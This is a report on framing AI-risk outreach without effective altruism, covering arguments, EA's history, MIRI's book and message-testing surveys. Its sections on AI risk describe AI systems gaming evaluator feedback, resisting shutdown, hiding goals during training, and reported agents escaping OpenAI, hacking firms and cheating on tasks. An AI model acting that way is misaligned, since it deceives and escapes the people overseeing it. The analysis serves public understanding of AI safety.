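# Presenting AI safety to general audiences without an effective altruism framing: how outreach is designed and what its measured reach shows

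## Effective altruism, AI risk and what it means to separate them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially severe harm from advanced ones. Many of the first people to work on it belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. EA has moral premises unfamiliar to most people, its own vocabulary and, since the downfall of one of its best-known donors in 2022, a damaged reputation. Anyone explaining the dangers of AI to the general public therefore has to decide how much of EA to include. This is a choice about framing, which changes the reasons, examples, words and speakers used to present a factual claim but not the claim itself.

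### The argument for AI risk

The basic argument about AI risk has three steps. Companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Nobody can yet reliably make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals could do harm that people could not undo.

Few people dispute the opening step, since the companies announce the ambition themselves. The fullest review of the difficulty of controlling goals is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It concludes that no training method reliably yields the behaviour developers want, and that researchers often cannot trace why a system gave a particular output. The difficulty starts with training, in which developers score a system's outputs and adjust it until the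 scores rise, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The score captures only part of what they want. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

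80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with close ties to effective altruism, uses the word "goal" in its long article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* without making any claim about an inner life. In this sense, a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination if describing it that way helps people predict what it will do.

Most of the disagreement is about the step to irreversible harm. A system can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources. A capable system with an unintended goal would therefore have reason to resist being switched off. Shulman and Thornley add, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that it would also have reason to perform well in training and conceal the goal until AI systems were strong enough to defeat any human response. Researchers call this outcome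 loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that it would require systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

By August 2026 researchers had studied several of the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the results as evidence about individual abilities, but not as enough to show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It describes assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science. Under any framing, a speaker who presents the argument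 to the public is presenting a forecast with some experimental support.

### What effective altruism adds to the argument

The movement's principles concern how to choose among good causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* include scope sensitivity (saving a billion lives matters more than saving ten) and impartiality (giving no extra weight to people because they resemble us or live near us). Since money and time are limited, effective altruists compare causes by what a given amount of either will achieve. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction, gives the standard example that governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500. When the result is uncertain, effective altruists multiply its value by its probability, so a 10% chance of saving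 100 lives is worth 10 lives in expectation, which is better than saving 5 for certain. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. On that view, existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) outweigh nearly everything else.

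Hardly any of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. 80,000 Hours breaks its case into five claims. Four elaborate the argument above: people will probably build systems with long-term goals, such systems may seek power, they could succeed, and developers might build them without enough safeguards. The fifth is that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, meaning that few people do it and more of it would help. The number of people studying a danger does not change how serious it is. The fifth claim matters to readers deciding which of the world's problems deserves their career or donation, and most members of the public are not deciding that.

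The case for reducing AI risk does not depend on impartiality either. An AI catastrophe on the scale described would threaten listeners and their children, so they can care about preventing it without being concerned for distant strangers. The wider philosophy is optional even among people who work on the problem. A commenter in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, writes that many "EA" AI safety people do not accept neutrality between causes and "are simply focused on a near-term existential threat."

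Longtermism is harder to remove, because many of the best-known statements of the case for AI safety rely on it. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think it a poor basis for public policy, because many people reject its premise that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and because accepting that premise seems to require extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, 5% for full-scale nuclear war) and derive a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. If such an event kills at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about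 ten times the risk from car accidents. The same calculation for AI alone gives about 0.6%.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the value that people place on their own survival, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worthwhile even when he gives no weight to future generations.

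Both calculations still multiply a probability by a loss, which is a modest form of expected-value reasoning that people also use when they buy insurance. The results depend heavily on the probability. At one in a million, Jones's valuation would justify spending only $10 per person, and an argument for large sacrifices would have to count future generations again. The case for AI safety therefore separates cleanly from longtermism only for people who think the risk is not tiny. Ord, one source of these numbers, is a founder of the effective altruism movement, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave a 5% probability to human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, though they suspect that small changes in the question shift such answers.

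### How the two became joined

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control long before effective altruism existed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the modern field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed advanced AI as an existential risk. Effective altruism began separately. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Its early causes included malaria and the welfare of farm animals.

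Effective altruism and concern about AI risk grew together during the 2010s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with links to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the field, describes an imaginary but typical recruit, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums where people debate how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models, then reads safety research on those forums in the evenings. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.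 Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who lead the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

None of this happened to the movement's older causes. According to a comparison in the forum discussion, effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world's development assistance for health came to nearly $70 billion. That field would have carried on without them, whereas "AI safety grew up inside EA", as another participant puts it. So for years AI safety organisations could hardly avoid explaining how they related to the movement, which malaria charities have never needed to do.

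Then the setting changed twice within about six months. During 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and effective altruism's most prominent supporter, had committed large sums to the movement's causes through the FTX Future Fund. Its grants paid for organisations, research and media that spread longtermist ideas about AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund dissolved, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The field lost a major funder, and the movement's name acquired an association with a financial scandal. (Officials of the Trump administration gave it a political one in September 2026, when they attacked effective altruism by name.)

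The other change was the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers thought that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and wanted them to know how many others shared it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

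For outreach, the list of names mattered at least as much as the sentence. Before then, speakers who raised extinction from AI could mostly cite only Bostrom and the movement's own organisations. Afterwards they could also cite the people who wrote the standard textbooks and, from 2025, a series of international reports with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

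### What leaving effective altruism out can mean

People who recommend presenting AI safety "without an EA framing" may mean any of three things. They may want to leave out effective altruism's moral premises, and so not discuss future generations or how AI compares with malaria as a use of money. They may want to leave out the name. Or they may want to stop trying to recruit the audience into the movement, so that a listener who becomes worried about AI but never hears of effective altruism counts as a success.

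*Effective altruism in depth* has all three elements. It connects AI to longtermism, uses the movement's name, and ends with an invitation to an eight-week introductory course. The CAIS statement has none of them. Plenty of material has some of these elements but not others. For example, a student group can hope its guests will join even if it talks only about the danger to people alive today, and a film can argue entirely from the trillions of people who might never be born without mentioning a movement.

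The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. An experiment that deletes the words "effective altruism" from a paragraph can test the effect of the name, but not of longtermism. Changing the wording also does not change who is speaking. An organisation whose money and staff come from the movement can remove the label from its website, and a journalist can put it back in the first paragraph of an article. Giving up recruitment is a different kind of change because it affects which events and courses exist. One participant in the forum discussion met someone at a 2023 effective altruism conference in London who had not realised that AI safety would be on the programme, and who came only because someone suggested it after an AI safety fellowship. Other people interested in AI safety presumably did not attend.

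### Five outcomes that outreach can have

Studies of outreach measure quite different things under the heading of success.

| Outcome | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people met the message, and for how long? | Views, book sales, viewer-minutes (one person watching one minute of video) |
| Liking | Did they find it clear, interesting or compelling? | Ratings, or repeated choices of the best and worst of several messages |
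| Belief | Do they now think differently about the risk? | The same question before and after, or a comparison with people who saw something else |
| Salience | How high do they rank the issue among the problems they think important? | Rankings of public issues |
| Action | What did they do? | Letters to legislators, donations, course enrolments, votes |

Campaign planners have long treated persuasion as a chain of steps. The psychologist William McGuire divided it into thirteen, from exposure to the message through liking and comprehension to a decision to act and beyond. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning tool for an American health campaign, draws the practical conclusion that some of the audience drops out at each stage. Invented figures show how these losses multiply. If a video reaches a million people and keeps one in ten at each of the four steps after reach, it moves 100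 people to act. A talk series that reaches 10,000 people and keeps half at each step moves 625.

Researchers can easily overlook the people who would never choose to read a message, because in most communication studies the researcher puts it in front of the participants, a problem that *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* calls "forced exposure". In one trial in twelve British pharmacies, where health leaflets were free and close at hand, uptake ranged from 50% to 72%, and an essay on AI risk faces more competition for attention. Ratings of a message can also mislead. According to *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*, judgements of how effective a message seems mostly capture early stages such as attention and comprehension. They are a much weaker guide to whether anyone's attitude changed. Even a person who comes to accept that AI could kill everyone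 may still vote on other issues, such as rents, because AI risk has not become a priority for them.

The chain is also open to doubt. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) followed adults in New South Wales through an obesity campaign. In *From awareness to behaviour*, they note that campaigns commonly rely on such models and that researchers have rarely tested them. *Implications of mass communication theory for asymmetric public relations evaluation* rejects "domino" models, in which each effect triggers the next, as too simple. For example, people can sign a petition because a friend asked them to, and work out what they think about AI afterwards.

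## The case for describing a danger to people alive today

The bluntest way to explain why AI risk matters to an audience, without mentioning future generations, is to say that AI could kill them. In *“Long-termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists were opening with moral philosophy, by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates were roughly right, AI with the wrong goals might kill anyone under about 50 in 2022, along with everyone they knew. Alexander thought this was a much stronger reason to care than the welfare of distant descendants.

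Alexander also expected this framing to start better arguments. A listener who hears "this may kill you" will ask whether that is really likely, which the speaker needs to discuss anyway. If the speaker talks about the year 30,000 instead, the listener may object that nobody can foresee the effects of today's actions that far ahead, and the conversation gets stuck there. Alexander made an exception for philosophers motivated by longtermism, who he thought should say so.

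### What a 1% chance amounts to

Neel Nanda (2022) made much the same case in *Post 45* two months earlier, shortly after he started work at Anthropic. He works on AI safety full-time but doesn't really identify as a longtermist, and he gives people alive now more weight than distant generations. He proposed arguing only that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance, because he thought each further claim risked losing the listener.

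Nanda supports the AI claim with the common argument that AI systems could end up with unintended goals. He also argues that very capable systems are likely: evolution produced general intelligence in the human brain despite severe limits on energy and skull size, so engineers can probably produce it too, and nothing suggests that human ability is the limit. He puts the risk at 10–20%, but he asks listeners to accept only 1%, so those who find his estimate far too high can still agree with his conclusion.

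For example, applying that 1% to the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive gives 82 million expected deaths, without counting future people. This is an average of a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everybody does. It measures the size of the danger, not whether anyone can reduce it. A programme's benefit depends on how much it lowers the risk. Lowering it from 1% to 0.99% would save 820,000 lives in expectation.

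### Survival is not altruism

An organiser of the effective altruism group at Microsoft complains in *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (2022) that "altruism" is an odd word for acting on the fear that you and your family might die. The organiser worries about AI and pandemics mainly out of fear for friends and family, and suspects that most people would too. A movement that presents the problem as a form of altruism loses those people, as well as people who came to help the poor and find the movement preoccupied with extinction. The organiser gives talks at Microsoft on choosing effective charities, and fears that listeners who later look up the movement will feel duped. One remedy in the post is a separate movement for preventing extinction, which would attract talent with money and status and require no moral thought experiments.

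A commenter replied with a calculation that assumes AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, the whole safety field can cut that risk by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. Under those assumptions, the researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. An altruist would value that at about 7,000 expected lives saved, but it would be a terrible use of a career for someone who cares only about staying alive, because the commenter estimates that 20 minutes of moderate exercise does more for a person's odds of survival.

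The organiser conceded the point about careers but said that most outreach has another purpose. Voters will support monitoring wastewater for new pathogens because pathogens frighten them and supporting it requires almost nothing of them. On this reasoning, people who fear for their own safety will want the government to act, though that fear is a weak reason to change jobs.

### The comparison with other charity

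Alexander claimed that longtermists and thoughtful people who ignore the far future rarely disagree in practice. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland found this suspiciously convenient. He set the value of future people to zero and estimated the cost of saving one life, or the equivalent in animal welfare, by different means.

| Type of work | Rough cost per life saved |
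|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Extinction-level pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

The AI figure comes from multiplying a few guesses. 80,000 Hours estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed this spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He took Ord's 10% as the starting risk and read the 1% as a relative cut, which lowers the risk to 9.9%. Among 8 billion people, that would save 8 million lives at $375 each.

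Lifland called AI safety work and bednets approximately equal in cost per life saved. The estimates put AI safety work at one-twelfth the cost, but many of them could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. He concluded that putting existential risks first is "not a slam dunk" unless future people count.

The AI estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Using Nanda's 1% risk instead of Ord's 10% raises the cost to $3,750, close to that of bednets, and a risk of 0.1% raises it to $37,500. One commenter expected donations after the first billion dollars or so to achieve 10 to 100 times less, which would raise the cost by the same factor. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought the projects then available for funding would reduce AI risk substantially less than 80,000 Hours had assumed. Counting today's population against a risk spread over a century is also a problem,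 because many of those people will have died of other causes by then and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

The estimates in the other rows are no more certain. The range for existential risk in general comes from a proposed rule about what funders should be willing to pay, and a commenter pointed out that such a rule can't show that projects this cost-effective exist. For pandemics, Lifland started from a published estimate of about $104,000 per life, which its source called conservative, and chose the optimistic end of a hundredfold adjustment. The animal welfare estimate depends on how much weight a chicken's suffering is given. Anyone who gives it great weight also has to consider that human extinction would end factory farming.

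Alexander answered in the comments that nobody choosing between saving their family and giving chickens bigger cages will consult a table like this. But he admitted that his own concern rests on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that a speaker who believes this and leaves it out is being somewhat dishonest, especially with people who might devote their careers to the problem. He was less sure that policymakers need to hear it, and he agreed that society should do more about these risks even if future people have no moral weight, which is all a message to the general public has to establish.

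### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has taken the blunt approach furthest. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it now put policy and communications ahead of technical AI safety research, and that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted to reach policymakers first, then their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, whose votes elected politicians want. The staff planned a short book for general readers and a longer online reference for the complications the book would skip.

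The book came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It runs to about 60,000 words, according to Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, and has three parts: the argument, a story about how an AI might take over, and what to do. A review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, breaks the case into five premises, here in simpler words:

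1. A superintelligent AI, meaning one smarter than humans at everything, could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
3. Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.
4. Nobody can soon build such an AI without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals.
5. Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, so any step worth taking is worth taking now.

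The book has to convince readers of far more than Nanda's 1% argument does. Its title is too strong unless they find each step close to certain, whereas someone can doubt every step of Nanda's argument and still conclude that the danger deserves attention.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend such confidence by distinguishing hard predictions from easy ones, which Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considers one of the book's strong passages. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up. Similarly, they think they can predict that humans would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. In their view, the AI would not have to hate people to kill them. It might use up the oxygen, produce too much waste heat, or kill people to stop them from building a rival.

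The reviewer agrees with about half of the book and finds its first premise the strongest, comparing human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to trap a parent. The reviewer is less sure about the second premise, that developers could not shape an AI's wants well enough. Companies often fail to make their systems behave as they want, but a chatbot also gives the right answer to 2+2 every time. The book barely argues for its last two premises, although most intelligent disagreement is about the fourth. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that helps cure cancer and has no aims of its own. The reviewer would bet that companies end up with something superhuman in some respects but well short of the book's superintelligence. The title could then be true without anyone dying, because nobody would have built the kind of AI it warns about.

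A review in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, raises similar doubts. It calls the central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Events since the book's publication bear on the fourth premise. In a post on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The idea that advanced AI will only answer questions now looks less plausible. However, these agents were not superintelligent, and the incidents can't show that developers will fail to control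 later systems.

### Why the authors refuse to soften it

People repeatedly advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. MIRI declined, partly because many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach. It says many of their employees agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. It also believes that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that nobody will support a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown without hearing the full reason for it.

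In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares discusses speakers who fear superintelligence but talk about deepfakes or terrorists using chatbots instead. He thinks their arguments tend to sound slightly off because the speakers themselves consider those problems secondary. Even if they won a law against deepfakes, he argues, it would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. He adds that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

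Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a disagreement with a friend who helped draft the bill. The friend concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed, while Soares thought this one was already too weak to be believable, because supporters who really thought everyone might die would have asked for more than annual reports. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both views.

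He has better evidence from requests for endorsements. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. He also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023. The endorsements show that a blunt message can win over some serious people, but they don't show how ordinary readers respond, because people who agree to read an advance copy are not typical readers.

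MIRI has refused to soften its message, but it keeps one of its hopes in the background of a campaign whose main demand is to stop. In a footnote to its strategy, MIRI writes that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, and that it wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely.

### When the probability is small

As Jones's figures showed, a case that leaves out future people depends on the risk not being tiny. If the risk were one in a million, the expected deaths in the illustration would fall from 82 million to 8,200. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts this in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, published on Cold Takes. He thinks AI risk is so large and so neglected that it would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people it affects were much lower, but he is less convinced that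 very small risks would.

One commenter on Alexander's post, who works on these problems, doubted that a speaker can show the probability is high enough. He wrote that the usual arguments are brittle and that people can easily construct equally brittle ones for a low probability. His own estimate came from years of thinking about the subject, so he could offer a newcomer only testimony.

Much more testimony is now available. In *The Problem*, a free introduction to MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years reasonable, and also putting the existential threat at more than 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. These figures are all well above Nanda's threshold,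 but they are personal judgements, and Hinton's two answers suggest that even a leading expert holds them loosely. They may still be enough for the modest version of the argument, which would fail only if the experts had overestimated the risk by a factor of ten or more. They can't support the book's near-certainty.

Nanda's advice to anyone who rejects his 1% is to go back to the moral philosophy, since longtermism then matters a great deal more.

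### Sounding like science fiction

The blunt claim also resembles the plot of a film. William MacAskill, who was promoting a book on longtermism in 2022, replied to Alexander that many people simply hate the idea of AI risk and associate it with technology executives or doomsday cults. Another commenter, who often talked to newcomers to effective altruism, found it easier to interest them in future generations than to persuade them that AI might kill them personally. (Whether frightening people also leaves them feeling helpless is a separate worry.)

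The middle part of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a science fiction story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but later causes hundreds of rare cancers, which humans need the AI to cure. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the scenario isn't a prediction and that the book uses a story because stories can persuade where dry reasoning fails. Some reviewers were unconvinced. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in The New York Times, according to the page *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. The environmental writer Jeremy Williams (2026) wrote in *Book review* that he had read widely about AI that year but hadn't put the book on his list, and he called its title hyperbolic.

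A speaker can meet this objection by quoting the companies' leaders. The Argument cites Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in July 2025 that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", and Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that people were about to find out how far beyond human intelligence AI could go. The reviewer thinks the companies escape scrutiny because their plans sound too ludicrous for the public to take seriously. Quoting them shows that they are trying to build superintelligence, but the speaker still has to argue that they could succeed and that the result would kill people.

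### How much delay is worth

MacAskill's deeper objection was that people who accept a conclusion for a different reason may abandon it when circumstances change. Some people who give up beef for their health eat more chicken, which does nothing for animals. Similarly, people who care only about the present generation may hear how powerful AI could become, decide it might greatly extend their own lives, and want it developed sooner.

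Another invented calculation shows how much the two views can differ. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and that a delay would remove a 1% risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save an expected 82 million lives but lose 60 million a year, so it would stop being worthwhile after about 16 months. At a 10% risk, the limit would be nearly 14 years. A longtermist would accept a far longer delay in either case, because all future generations depend on the outcome.

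At a 90% risk, the same calculation justifies waiting more than a century. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore demand a worldwide halt without mentioning future generations, as long as readers accept a probability close to theirs. A speaker who claims only a 1% risk has a good argument for safety research and regulation, but a much weaker one for a long halt.

The two views also disagree about disasters that a few people survive. Someone who counts only people alive today considers a pandemic that kills 99% of humanity almost as bad as one that kills everyone. A longtermist considers the second far worse and may want to pay for refuges where a small group could rebuild. The disagreement matters less for AI, because the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaves no survivors.

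## The case for starting with jobs, children and other visible harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with harms that people can already see, above all lost jobs and damage to children, and using the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They argue that most people will stop listening if they hear that AI may kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to want it stopped. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make AI a public concern. Their co-authors are Jai Bhambra of the campaign agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take extinction seriously, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act.

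The paper argues that politicians lose few votes by ignoring public support for strict AI rules, because most people favour such rules but rank AI low among the problems they care about. Lobbyists and officials have most of the influence on such issues, and the AI industry has set up political funds to help elect legislators who oppose regulation. Campaigners therefore have to make AI a higher priority for voters. The paper credits the civil rights, climate and gun rights movements with doing this for their own causes, and says films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, had a similar effect.

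The authors think warnings of extinction have failed to do the same for AI since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their evidence is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the CAIS statement appeared in May 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time.

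One coincidence in timing is weak evidence that the story made people want regulation, and the paper acknowledges that search data are volatile. The low search figures for extinction also have another possible explanation. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) says that most lay people and policymakers have never heard the argument. Gabriel Alfour started the main lobbying campaign of ControlAI, a group that warns politicians about extinction. If he is right, the remedy is to tell more people about it.

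### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues think that telling more people about AI risk won't be enough, for three reasons. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people relieve by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their existing beliefs. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss it.

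The research behind this concerns other subjects, such as conversations with cancer patients and advertising. The paper's best example of an effective story is also about a death. The authors could answer that a stranger's death is easier to think about than one's own, but they also say the story grips parents because they imagine losing their own child. Some people who read about superintelligence do not turn away. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute article. The pilot is about AI, but it is also weak evidence, because people who have just read an article may report the change they think the researcher wants.

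The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square and twice as many for each square after that, without realising that the 64th square alone will require more than nine quintillion grains. Experiments have found that even highly educated people who know about this bias still underestimate such growth. The paper applies this to AI systems that help to build better AI systems, so that progress keeps speeding up. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, which describes that process, may feel unrealistic to readers who expect steady progress.

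This bias is well established in general, and it could explain why people think the danger is far off. But it can't explain why someone would reject Nanda's claim of a 1% risk within a lifetime, because that claim doesn't assume any particular speed of AI progress.

The last barrier is that people have no personal point of reference. People remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the films that help people imagine one also make it seem like fiction. *The Day After* moved the public on nuclear war even though most viewers had never experienced an atomic bomb. The authors argue that viewers could still relate to it because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

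Recent focus groups offer some support for this explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how separate groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, which is a problem for outreach that tries to overcome disbelief by quoting industry leaders. The August script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified and stopped treating the catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

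The August groups also heard other new material, including an open admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. If it does, people may need only a real example, not the personal experience the paper supposes, since no AI had hacked the participants themselves. A speaker can provide an example more easily than personal experience.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three barriers applies to AI. The barriers are possible explanations for a failure to mobilise people, and the search data only partly establish that failure.

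### A contest between 18 messages

The paper's new evidence is an online survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

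This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating every message highly, because they have to choose between messages. In this test, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,200 best picks and 500 worst picks would score 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

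| Theme | Result | Who responded more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More worst picks than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More worst picks than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
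| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

In the paper's detailed results, most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, but the youngest adults ranked it above two other themes. These results contradict the claim in the abstract that existential risk did worst in every group.

Wording also affected the scores. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. The researchers conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style, because jobs and children did well in every style they tried. But each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message makes up a third of a theme's score, and three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction.

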